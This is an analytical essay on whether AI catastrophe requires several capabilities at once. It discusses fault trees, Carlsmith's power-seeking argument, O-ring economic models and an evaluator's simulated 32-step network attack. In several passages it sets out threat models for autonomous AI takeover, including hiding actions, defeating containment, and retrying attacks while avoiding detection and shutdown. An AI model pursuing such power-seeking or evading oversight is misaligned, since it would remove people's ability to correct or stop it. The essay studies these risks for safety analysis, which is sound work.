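# Does AI catastrophe need several capabilities at once? The weakest-link argument

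## The weakest-link argument and how routes combine capabilities

According to the weakest-link argument, artificial intelligence (AI) cannot cause a catastrophe until it has every capability needed for one, so the earliest possible date depends on the capability that matures last. The premise is that a catastrophe would require several capabilities together, including planning, hacking, persuasion and acquiring money and computing power. A capability is something an AI system can do reliably at a stated level, such as finding and exploiting software flaws.

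AI systems are far above human level at some tasks and below it at others, which researchers call a jagged profile. Someone who accepts the weakest-link argument can treat the weaknesses as a safety margin. Critics will reply that a system may do great damage with the capabilities it already has, or that people may supply the ones it lacks.

"Catastrophe" covers several outcomes. In an autonomous takeover, an AI system gains lasting control over humanity without human direction. In human-directed misuse, people use an AI system to cause harm. Either could lead to extinction or another outcome from which humanity never recovers. A sub-existential catastrophe kills a great many people or does very large damage, but humanity can recover from it. The weakest-link argument looks most natural for takeover, which seems to require the most capabilities.

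### The premises and who relies on them

Few writers set the argument out in full. More often a sceptic or an evaluator points to a missing skill and concludes that the danger is some way off. That inference needs five premises:

1. Every route to catastrophe has a list of necessary capabilities, and the route fails if any of them is missing.
2. Strength in one capability does not make up for weakness in another.
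3. The AI system must have the capabilities itself. No human helper, existing tool or second AI system supplies a missing one.
4. The same slow capability is on the list for every route.
5. That capability is still below the necessary level and will be the last to reach it.

It follows that no catastrophe is possible before the slow capability matures, and that one becomes possible when it does.

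Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, comes closest to stating the argument explicitly. His Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) describes how a team of three examined whether an AI could exterminate humanity through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or climate change, leaving aside whether it would try. The team concluded that nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors, that a combination of pathogens might kill almost everyone but would still have to reach isolated communities, and that a few hundred megatons of very potent greenhouse gases would be enough to cause extinction. To succeed by any of these routes, an AI would need four things: the objective of causing extinction, control over the key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to carry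 on without people. The team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing.

That is the first premise, stated for extinction. Vermeer does not draw the comforting conclusion about dates. He thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. His list also depends on how demanding the outcome is. A commenter on *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an AI with control over a population could order part of it to make weapons and use them on the rest, with no deadline. If so, the date depends on the capabilities needed to win control, and the others needed for extinction can come afterwards.

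Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, gives a looser form of the sceptical case in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She lists gaps in the standard argument for existential risk ("x-risk"), and several of them amount to saying that intelligence is one input among many. Humans owe their power largely to shared knowledge and coordination. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, a scientist of legendary ability, working on it. Money, allies, social standing and evident trustworthiness also help an agent gain power, and an AI system might have little of any of them. Grace says that someone may be able to fill these gaps, and she does not claim that each missing input is fatal by itself. A reader who takes her list as a proof of safety has added the second and third premises.

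Evaluators use the same reasoning when they test a system for one dangerous capability, find it weak and treat the result as reassurance. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a system would need a range of advanced capabilities to bring about a loss of control. These include agentic capabilities (acting autonomously, planning, delegating, using tools), deception and autonomous replication, and most leading developers now test for various capabilities like these. But the report notes that experts do not agree on which combination, or what level, would be enough. A missing capability is therefore reassuring only if evaluators know that it is necessary. The report also distinguishes "passive" loss of control, in which people depend so heavily on AI for decisions that human control erodes. This can happen without any system defeating oversight, so most of the capabilities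 usually listed do not apply.

### Routes, thresholds and gates

A burglar has three ways into a house. He can pick the front-door lock and switch off the alarm, climb to an upstairs window and switch off the alarm, or talk the cleaner, who has a key and knows the alarm code, into letting him in. Each of these is a route, meaning one specific way for the outcome to come about, with the capabilities it requires. Each capability has a threshold, the level at which it is good enough for that route. For the first route, the burglar's lock-picking only has to be good enough to open this front door.

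A route is conjunctive if it works only when every capability it requires is above threshold, as with the lock and the alarm. The burglary as a whole is a disjunctive risk, because any one of the three routes is enough. If no burglar could switch off the alarm or persuade the cleaner, all three routes would be blocked. Those two capabilities form a cut set, a set of capabilities whose absence blocks every known route. Switching off the alarm is not a cut set by itself, because a burglar without that capability could still persuade the cleaner to open the door.

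The weakest-link argument holds only if a strong capability cannot make up for a weak one. Requirements of this kind are called non-compensatory. In countries where a driving licence requires both a theory test and a road test, for example, a candidate who fails the road test gets no licence, even with full marks in theory. Economists have formalised this case in O-ring models of production. Requirements are compensatory when a strength can offset a weakness, as when a course grades students on the sum of two exam papers. It is often unclear which kind of requirement an AI system faces. A system that is bad at persuading an employee to hand over a password might be good enough at hacking not to need the password.

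Engineers draw such structures as fault trees. A fault tree has an undesired "top event", such as damage to a reactor core, and branches downwards into the events that could bring it about. An AND gate passes a fault upwards only if all of its inputs occur. An OR gate passes it upwards if any one of them does. The burglary has an OR gate at the top and an AND gate under two of its three branches:

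(pick lock AND beat alarm) OR (reach window AND beat alarm) OR (persuade cleaner)

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the first large-scale use of the method to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The engineering vocabulary can mislead, because engineers call a smallest combination of failures that produces the top event a "minimal cut set". This corresponds to a route, whereas a cut set in the householder's sense prevents the event. Jackson and colleagues also warn that the classical method assumes analysts can identify the ways of failing in advance. That assumption holds reasonably well for a reactor but poorly for a general-purpose AI system in an open environment, where the tree may omit a way of failing.

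Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, applied the method to AI. The top event for Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, is a major global catastrophe caused by an artificial superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. Under it stands an AND gate with two inputs. A "seed AI" improves itself until it has a decisive advantage over humanity, and its actions are unsafe. Each input splits again into three conditions that must all hold:

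- For the decisive advantage, superintelligence through self-improvement has to be possible, people have to build the seed AI, and containment has to fail.
- For unsafe action, human attempts to give the AI safe goals have to fail, the AI has to fail to make its own goals safe, and nothing may deter it.

If any of the six conditions is missing, no catastrophe of this kind occurs. Barrett and Baum put no probabilities on the conditions because they judged many of the values too uncertain. Their tree covers only scenarios centred on recursive self-improvement, so a missing condition does not rule out other catastrophes, such as those caused by misuse.

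*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) uses both kinds of gate. It breaks a fast catastrophe into six conditions. One is a non-compensatory test, in which the system is competent to cause a catastrophe only if its control C reaches a level C\* and its knowledge K reaches a level K\*. The paper then distinguishes three prototypical routes. In a "disaster waiting to happen", the machinery for a catastrophe already exists behind a narrow authorisation barrier. In digital-first escalation, the decisive leverage is purely digital, so a system can quickly gain knowledge and turn it into control. In physical-domain innovation, the system has to learn from experiments, which take time, so the fast route fails however intelligent the system is. The weakest-link argument is most persuasive for this third route, which is only one of the three.

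The weakest-link argument also applies to defence. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) rates capabilities that governments would need in an AI crisis, and counts a capability as indispensable only if it has no substitute. In loss-of-control scenarios, up to 12 of the 13 rated capabilities are indispensable at once, so "one absent capability voids the response". The full list has 65 capabilities, so these counts are lower bounds. The capability an attacker needs therefore always depends partly on the defender. A mediocre hacking capability may be enough against a government that cannot shut down a data centre.

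### The date at which the first route opens

These definitions give a formula for the first dangerous date. Let t(c, r) be the date at which capability c reaches the threshold that route r requires. A conjunctive route opens when the last of its capabilities arrives, which is the maximum of those dates. Danger begins when the first route opens, which is the minimum over routes:

$$T = \min_{r}\ \max_{c \in r}\ t(c, r)$$

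A route's gating capability is the required capability that reaches its threshold last. The following dates are invented to show how the formula works.

| Route | Capabilities, with invented arrival years | Route opens |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous takeover | hacking 2029, planning 2031, persuasion 2033, acquiring resources 2036 | 2036 |
| Attack on infrastructure | hacking 2029, planning 2031 | 2031 |
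| Engineered pathogen | biological design 2030, help with laboratory work 2034 | 2034 |

The first dangerous date is 2031. Someone who looked only at takeover would have said 2036, and would have been right about takeover.

If the acquisition of resources arrives ten years later than the table assumes, takeover moves to 2046, but the earliest date at which any route opens stays at 2031. If human attackers do the planning for the attack on infrastructure, that route opens in 2029, when hacking arrives. If planning is delayed until 2036, takeover and the attack on infrastructure both open that year, and the pathogen route opens first, in 2034. No single capability is on all three lists, so a policymaker who wanted to block every route would need a cut set, such as planning together with help in the laboratory.

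The weakest-link argument is this formula without the minimum. It gives the right date if only one route exists, or if every route has the same gating capability, as the fourth premise claims. The formula also assumes that each threshold is fixed and that one capability can't make up for another. If one can, a route may open before all of the separate dates have passed.

### Independent and correlated arrivals

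Nobody knows when each capability will arrive, and the arrival dates may be correlated. Suppose a route needs four capabilities, each equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten years. Each one arrives on average at year 5. If the four are independent, the chance that all have arrived by year x is (x/10)⁴, which is one in sixteen at year 5, and the last arrives on average at year 8. (For n independent capabilities, the last arrives on average at year 10 × n/(n + 1).) If one underlying improvement drives all four, so that they always arrive together, the route opens on average at year 5, and the chance that it is open by then is one in two.

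The three years of apparent safety come entirely from assuming independence, because the estimates for the individual capabilities are the same in both cases.

For a disjunctive risk, where any one capability is enough, independence makes the risk arrive earlier. If each of the same four capabilities opens a route by itself, the first route opens on average at year 2 when the capabilities are independent and at year 5 when they arrive together. Anyone who thinks AI capabilities advance separately should therefore expect routes that need many capabilities to open late and the first single-capability route to open early. Test scores across many AI models offer some evidence on how closely capabilities rise together.

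### Capabilities and conditions

Much of the conjunctive reasoning about AI risk concerns conditions other than capabilities. Of Barrett and Baum's six conditions, only the possibility of superintelligence is plainly about what an AI could do. The creation of a seed AI depends on human decisions, containment depends partly on safeguards, and the rest concern goals and deterrence. Vermeer calls his four requirements capabilities, but one is an objective and another is control over physical systems, which an AI might gain through skill or be given by its operators.

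The best-known list is by Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). It concerns systems with advanced capability, the ability to make and carry out plans, and a realistic understanding of the power that their actions could bring them. An existential catastrophe occurs by 2070 if six things are true:

1. Building such systems becomes possible and financially feasible.
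2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Systems that do not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do and are still attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended and high-impact ways.
5. Some of this power-seeking scales up until it permanently disempowers humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

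Carlsmith's argument involves capabilities mainly in its first condition and, less explicitly, in its fifth. To count as having advanced capability, a system has to outperform the best humans on some set of tasks that confer significant power, such as scientific research, strategy, engineering, hacking or persuasion, but it does not have to do so on all of them. So although the argument requires all its conditions to hold, it gives little support to the claim that catastrophe requires a full set of capabilities.

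A capability that is missing today usually arrives later, so a weak link among capabilities delays a catastrophe. But a condition such as a strong incentive to deploy may never hold, or may lapse when a government changes the law, so a weak link among conditions makes a catastrophe unlikely, and it can stay unlikely even after every capability has arrived.

### Carlsmith, Soares and the multiple-stage fallacy

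Carlsmith multiplied his estimates for the six conditions and got a roughly 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk* reports that he raised the figure to above 10% a year later. Six probabilities of about 61% multiply to about 5%, so the total can be low even if no single condition looks improbable.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), disagreed with both Carlsmith's numbers and the form of his argument. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* he assigned probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95% to the premises of a three-premise version, which multiply to about 77%. More broadly, he argues that ruin is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several failures is enough to cause it. For humanity to survive, a workable plan for deploying AI safely must exist and a leading organisation must adopt it, researchers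 must solve the technical problem of giving an AI the right goals, and the organisation that gets there first must recognise a real solution and act on it. Soares puts the chance of disaster above 90%. He grants that these conditions are correlated, since they all depend on how competent humanity is, and that meeting some could make others less necessary. For example, a good enough technical solution might reduce the need for coordination between companies.

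Soares's list covers ways human precautions could fail but assumes that an AI with bad goals would be able to win, which is the step that matters most for the weakest-link argument. One commenter objected that the list does not even state this assumption as a premise. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) does make a disjunctive claim about abilities. It argues that for systems with general skill in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, many different advantages, including speed and mathematical ability, "individually suffice" to outperform humans quickly. This would undercut the claim that AI needs a full set of capabilities if outperforming humans at science led directly to overpowering them. Grace's points about money, allies and shared knowledge are reasons to doubt that one leads directly to the other.

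An argument's form depends partly on whether the writer counts ways to survive or ways to die. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four layers of protection: science stalls, humanity bans the research, powerful systems turn out to have harmless goals, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Destruction requires all four to fail, so the argument is conjunctive. They still conclude that ruling out significant risk would require unreasonable confidence in the layers. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* treats purely conjunctive and purely disjunctive models as simplifications and allows mixed cases, in which a disaster follows if A and B are both true or if C is.

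A reply to Soares in the same online debate took a mixed view of this kind. Its author argued that four things have to go wrong in any one AI project: the system has an incentive to take over, its developers fail to give it the right goals, it gets access to real-world resources, and it is powerful enough to succeed. With rough conditional probabilities of 35%, 25%, 75% and 80%, the risk from the first project is 5.25%. Much more pessimistic numbers give about 45%. The author expects many more projects to follow, each with its own chance of failure, and puts the overall risk at around 25%. The reply also points out that ten necessary conditions with a probability of 99% each still leave a chance of about 90%, so knowing that an outcome requires several conditions tells us very little about how likely it is.

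The standard objection to Carlsmith's method is the "multiple-stage fallacy", a term associated with MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. The online reference entry *Multiple stage fallacy*, on Arbital, illustrates it with a forecast from August 2015. The statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, which put his overall chance at no more than 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75%. According to the entry, a low forecast in August may have been reasonable, but Silver's estimates for the later stages were too low for a world in which Trump had already passed the earlier ones.

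Arbital gives several reasons why such products come out too low. Forecasters multiply absolute probabilities where they need conditional ones. Even those who know the rule don't update their beliefs enough when they only imagine that the early stages have happened. They also treat optional stages as necessary. They prefer moderate probabilities, so every extra stage lowers the product, and a motivated sceptic can always add another. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes a related complaint about Carlsmith's framing, which starts from the steps to catastrophe. The reviewer suspects that a reader who started from the steps to lasting safety would estimate a higher risk.

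The answer to the objection is that the multiplication itself is sound. For any three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

and no forecaster can go wrong by using an identity. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, notes that Carlsmith does make each premise conditional on the earlier ones, which meets the plainest form of the charge. Carlsmith himself has replied that refusing to break a claim into parts can hide how much it assumes, and he added a version with fewer premises as a check. What survives of the objection is psychological: whether he, or anyone, revises far enough at each step. The opposite error exists too, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out. Ten independent routes at 10% each give a total of 65%. If the ten are really one route under ten descriptions, the total is 10%.

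Both errors carry over from probabilities to dates. If capabilities arrive independently and at random over ten years, the last of four arrives on average at year 8, the last of nine at year 9 and the last of nineteen at year 9.5, whatever the capabilities are. A sceptic can therefore get a later date by lengthening the list, but the delay is spurious if the extra items are optional or a person could supply them. Adding a route can only bring the first dangerous date forward, so a writer can get an earlier date just as easily by adding vague routes. An estimate is only as trustworthy as its author's evidence that each route needs every item on its list and nothing else.

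## The Challenger O-ring and production models with weak links

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Rubber seals called O-rings closed the joints of its booster rockets. Record cold at launch made the rubber brittle, and hot gas leaked through a joint. The quality of the shuttle's thousands of other components made no difference.

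The economist Michael Kremer named a model of production after the Challenger accident. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) considers work made up of many tasks, where a mistake in any one of them can ruin the product. For example, a company can fail because of bad marketing even if its design, manufacturing and accounting are excellent. Economists now use models of this kind to estimate how much AI will speed up growth. The models also put the weakest-link argument into mathematical form, so we can check whether reasoning about how people make things also applies to how someone might destroy them.

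### Multiplying the qualities of tasks

In Kremer's model, a worker's quality q at a task is the share of the product's maximum value that remains, on average, after the worker has done the task. A q of 0.95 could describe someone who does the task perfectly 95% of the time and otherwise ruins the product, or someone who always leaves it with 95% of its value. Different workers make mistakes independently, so the qualities multiply. If we leave out capital, a firm with n tasks can expect to produce

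$$E(y) = nB \times q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n$$

where B is the output per worker when everyone performs perfectly.

Small differences in quality compound across tasks. A firm with ten tasks keeps about 90% of the maximum value if every q is 0.99, but only about 60% if every q is 0.95. Kremer used this to explain why wages differ so much between rich and poor countries. He also assumed that quantity cannot substitute for quality, so a restaurant can't replace a good chef with two mediocre ones.

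Suppose that a route to catastrophe requires four capabilities, and that an AI system has qualities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 in them. The product is 0.073, which is lower than the weakest quality. Perfecting the three strong capabilities would raise the product only to 0.1, whereas improving the weak one from 0.1 to 0.2 would double the product. So far this supports the weakest-link argument.

But the model also predicts where people will direct their efforts. A firm whose other workers are excellent gains the most from an excellent worker in the last job, so it will bid the most for one. If the other three workers each have a quality of 0.9, raising the last worker's quality from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.073 to the product of all four. If the other three are at 0.5, the same improvement adds only 0.0125. Similarly, a developer or an attacker whose AI system has a single weakness has the strongest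 reason to fix it. A weakness that lasted for years while the system's other capabilities were mediocre may therefore be fixed quickly once they become good.

### From the minimum to the maximum

Multiplication is one of many ways to combine capabilities. A formula called the power mean covers a whole range of them:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{x_1^p + x_2^p + \dots + x_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

The x's are the capability levels, and p sets how far a strong capability can make up for a weak one. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the minimum, which is the weakest-link rule. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of Kremer's product. At p = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as p rises towards infinity it approaches the maximum.

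Economists call this formula a constant-elasticity production function. They usually write it with an elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input replaces another and is related to p by p = (σ − 1)/σ. They also usually give more important inputs larger weights. The table applies the formula to the four capabilities above with equal weights, then shows the effect of perfecting the strong ones or improving the weak one.

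| Rule | σ | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | Strong ones rise to 1.0 | Weak one rises to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Power mean with p = −2.33 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 1 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Average (p = 1) | infinite | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Maximum | none | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

If a route needs a combined level of 0.5, this system is harmless under the first three rules and dangerous under the last three, even though its capabilities are the same in every row. An evaluator who has measured all four capabilities perfectly must still know how they combine to tell whether the system can complete the route.

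The weakest-link argument holds only under a rule near the top of the table. Even under the geometric mean, the other capabilities compensate enough for the system to pass the 0.5 threshold with one capability almost absent.

The numbers must also be on a common scale. In Kremer's model, 0.9 means that 90% of the value remains. Nobody has an equivalent unit for persuasion and hacking. Test scores don't provide one, because 90% may be much easier to score on one test than on the other.

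### How weak links slow automation

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) applied Kremer's multiplication to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism.

Suppose a worker has eight hours for four tasks, and the quality of each task is the number of hours spent on it divided by four, up to a maximum of 1. With two hours per task, each quality is 0.5 and the product of the four qualities is 0.0625. A machine then takes over one task and does it at a quality of 0.4, below the worker's 0.5. But the worker now has two hours and forty minutes for each of the other three, which raises their quality to 0.67, and the product nearly doubles to 0.119.

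Gans and Goldfarb derive three results:

- Automating one task changes how much a firm gains from automating the others, so it is a mistake to assess tasks one at a time.
- Firms may need to automate several tasks together, so adoption can jump even when the machines improve smoothly.
- Workers' income can rise under partial automation, because the tasks they still do become more valuable.

They conclude that common measures of how exposed jobs are to AI, which add up the risk task by task, overstate how many workers will lose their jobs.

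This is reassuring for workers but less so for anyone worried about misuse. A human attacker who gives one time-consuming task to an AI system can also concentrate on the rest. The system can therefore increase the danger long before it can do every task the attack requires, even if it does its own task worse than the attacker would.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, used weak links to model the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set σ at 0.3, close to the minimum rule. People or machines can do each task, and firms switch to machines when these become cheaper. Since every task is essential, infinite output of some tasks still leaves total output finite. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, total output is multiplied by

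$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Software accounts for about 2% of US output. Making it infinitely productive would raise total output by about 2% if σ were 0.5, and by less if σ were 0.3. Jones and Tonetti put all cognitive work at a third of the economy, and making it infinitely productive would raise output by just under a fifth if σ were 0.3. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a similar calculation by Jones, in which AI replaces half of all economic inputs and output rises by 19%. The formula gives that figure if σ is 0.2.

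Jones and Tonetti then simulated the future with automation speeding up research as well as production. In one version, machines improve as they have in US private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at constant growth. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. (An infinite income means that the model has broken down, but it does indicate extremely fast growth.)

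The explosion comes only when machines have taken over the last weak links, as the weakest-link argument would predict. How long that takes depends heavily on the assumptions. The paper is a preliminary draft. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks firms had automated in each year. They estimate that machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people doing the same tasks. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

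In *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, Balsinde adds that humanity may have time to solve several problems, including the existential risks of AI, before economic growth explodes. This applies the weakest-link argument to the whole economy, and it assumes that the weak links that delay growth also delay the dangers.

### A simulated attack with 32 steps

A cyberattack is a natural case for Kremer's product because the attacker has to complete a series of steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, built a simulated network attack with 32 steps. In April 2026 a model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the model completed it in 6 of 10.

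If all 32 steps are equally difficult and independent, the chance of completing the attack is the chance of completing one step, multiplied by itself 32 times. Working backwards gives

$$0.3^{1/32} \approx 0.963 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.6^{1/32} \approx 0.984$$

A success rate of about 96.3% per step would explain the first result and about 98.4% the second, so an improvement of about two percentage points per step is enough to double the rate of complete attacks. In a long chain, a system can look almost harmless until it is very reliable at each step. A system that succeeds at 90% of steps would complete the attack only 3% of the time, while one that succeeds at 99% would complete it 72% of the time.

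In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) found a similar jump in a model of ordinary office work. A firm can let AI carry out several consecutive steps and have a person check only the final output. Adding another step to the chain saves a check but lowers the chance that the whole chain succeeds. As AI improves, the best arrangement may stay the same for a while and then change abruptly when a longer chain becomes worthwhile. A firm can even benefit from giving AI a step that a person would do better, if AI is already doing the steps on either side. Demirer and colleagues also found that AI-executed steps tend to come in unbroken blocks in real workflows, as the model predicts.

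The figures of 96.3% and 98.4% are only an illustration, because they assume that every step is equally difficult, and the steps almost certainly differ. A model that always completes 31 steps and has a 30% chance at the remaining one would also finish 3 times in 10 on average. The attack would then have a real weakest link, and improving at that step alone would be enough. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by checking where failed attempts stopped, since failures would occur at the same step if one step is responsible and at many different steps if all are equally difficult.

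The steps are probably not independent either. A good decision early on may make several later steps easier, and a mistaken belief about the network may make them all fail. A model may also find a way around a step or try it repeatedly, in which case 96.3% is its success rate after all its tries, and its rate on the first try may be much lower.

Ten attempts is also a small number. With 3 successes out of 10, a 95% confidence interval for the true completion rate runs from about 7% to 65%, or a success rate of 92% to 99% per step. The interval for 6 out of 10 runs from about 26% to 88%. The two intervals overlap so much that these results alone are weak evidence of an improvement.

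### Why an attacker is unlike a factory

A low success rate may be less of an obstacle for an attacker than for a manufacturer. A manufacturer wants most of its products to work, but an attacker may need only one success and can throw the failures away.

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of completing some step, such as guessing how to get past a login page. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 is

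$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

The step that looked like the weakest link now has an 88% chance of success. Someone who had to repeat the entire four-step route from the example above, with its 7.3% chance of success per attempt, would still have a 78% chance of completing it at least once in 20 attempts.

Retries help only if the failures are partly a matter of luck. If one network in ten has a certain flaw and the attacker can exploit nothing else, all 20 tries against a network without that flaw will fail. The attacker would have to try other networks, which could work for a criminal who will take money from anyone but wouldn't help a spy who wants one ministry's secrets. Some tries are also slow or expensive, particularly when they involve laboratory work.

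Detection limits retries too. If each failure carries a 10% risk that defenders notice and shut the attacker out for good, the chance of success within 20 tries falls from 88% to 52%. If the risk is 50%, the chance of success falls to 18%, which is not much better than with a single try. So even if defenders cannot prevent each attempt, they can still make the attacker's weak capability matter by noticing failures and responding. For an autonomous takeover this may be the main constraint, since a failed attempt could lead people to shut the system down everywhere.

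The attacker also chooses the route, so the formula for the first dangerous date takes a minimum over routes. A car manufacturer, by contrast, has to fit brakes even if it is bad at making them.

An attacker can also buy a missing part, such as a stolen password, a ready-made hacking tool or a specialist's help. In the example above, an attacker who buys the fourth capability at a quality of 0.9 raises the combined level to 0.9 under every rule in the table. Firms buy skills too, but Jones and Tonetti are concerned with human labour for an entire economy. Nobody can buy that from elsewhere, whereas an attacker may need one person for a week.

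The growth models apply well to a catastrophe in which an AI system exterminates humanity and survives. The system would have to keep power stations, mines and chip factories running without people, which is one of Vermeer's four requirements for extinction. It would need machines for nearly every essential task, so the weak links that delay explosive growth would also delay its independence. Those weak links would not delay a system that could get people to keep working for it, or one whose goals did not include its own survival.

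### Weak links in the target

Jones himself thinks that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damaging one link of a chain can do great harm (*A.I. and Our Economic Future*, 2026). His example is an AI that is superhuman at software engineering, which a malicious person uses to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. That AI might be unable to run a bank or a laboratory. According to Future Economist, a blog that reported on one of his lectures, most of the benefits come after AI has automated every task in a chain, while harm can begin with limited deployment.

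The same arithmetic applies to an economy under attack. Suppose it depends on four services, each working at a level of 0.9, and an attacker reduces one of them to 0.1. With σ at 0.3, the combined level falls from 0.9 to 0.18, though the other three are untouched. If the services could easily replace each other, so that only their average mattered, it would fall to 0.7. The harder services are to replace with one another, the more trouble an AI that is good at only one thing has transforming the economy, and the more damage an attacker can do by disabling a single service.

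The more essential parts a system has, the harder it is to defend. If it has 100, and each independently has a 99% chance of withstanding an attack, the chance that all of them hold is about 37%.

Jones's reversal shows that the growth models can't support the conclusion that AI becomes dangerous only once its last weak link is fixed. But an attacker may still need several capabilities to reach a target's one weak link. Breaking into a virology laboratory's computers, for example, may take the 32 steps of AISI's simulation, and turning what is there into an epidemic would take further capabilities.

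The damage also depends on how people respond. Jones gives supply chains during the Covid-19 pandemic as an example of weak links. Supply failures were costly, but firms found other suppliers and redesigned products, and the economy recovered. An input that nothing can replace in the first week often has a substitute a year later, so σ in the formula rises over time. The reversal therefore applies most clearly to sudden damage and to sub-existential catastrophes. To cause extinction or permanent loss of control, an attacker would have to break something that people could not repair or do without.

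### Tasks that nobody has to do

The blog Bayesian Investor objects that Jones assumes a fixed set of tasks. Its author expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because AI will exceed human productivity by about 2030 at every task that growth requires. The author expects weak links such as energy to remain, but mostly not to involve human labour. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people seem likely to keep doing for decades, including caring for a confused patient with dementia and playing professional sports. Bayesian Investor replies that some of these may resist automation but that growth does not depend on them.

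The forecast goes far beyond the evidence for it. It relies largely on AI's rapid progress at cognitive tasks and on the author's claim that physical tasks will follow the same pattern. But the objection to the list of tasks does not depend on the forecast. If a task is on the list only because people have always done it, a machine's failure at that task is not evidence about what the machine can achieve without it.

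Jones and Tonetti anticipate part of this. They define tasks broadly, as things that people have always had to do, and treat inventions as new procedures for doing them. Farmers, for example, have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a tractor guided by GPS. Jones and Tonetti also consider a model in which new products bring new tasks, and find it much more complicated but with many of the same predictions.

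The distinction between a task and a procedure matters just as much for a list of dangerous capabilities. An attacker must perform the task of gaining access to the network, but persuading an employee to reveal a password is only one procedure for doing so. A list that includes procedures may therefore lead to an estimate that AI will become dangerous later than it actually does.

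## Benchmark scores and whether AI capabilities rise together

A catastrophe that requires several AI capabilities becomes possible later if they arrive independently than if one underlying improvement drives them all. Researchers look for such a common improvement by comparing many AI models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks such as maths problems or programming exercises. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so capabilities seem to rise together. How much this weakens the weakest-link argument depends on why the scores rise together and on which capabilities the benchmarks cover.

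### From a table of scores to a general factor

Here are invented scores, in per cent, for four models on three tests.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 5 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 15 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| D | 80 | 70 | 20 |

The models rank in the same order in maths and coding, and in nearly the same order in persuasion. The correlation is 0.99 between maths and coding scores, 0.80 between maths and persuasion, and 0.71 between coding and persuasion, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise together in a straight line and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

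Principal component analysis condenses a table like this one. It first puts the tests on a common scale by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation. It then finds the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the three scores that spreads the models out the most, with a limit on the total size of the weights. The second component is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. In the example, the first component gives the tests similar weights (0.61, 0.59 and 0.54) and accounts for 89% of the variation, so one number per model could replace all three columns with little loss of information.

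If every pair of n tests has the same correlation r, the first component's share is

$$\frac{1 + (n-1)\,r}{n}$$

With five tests, the first component accounts for 20% of the variance when r is 0, 60% when r is 0.5 and 90% when r is 0.875. So even when it accounts for 60%, a model can easily be good at one thing and bad at another.

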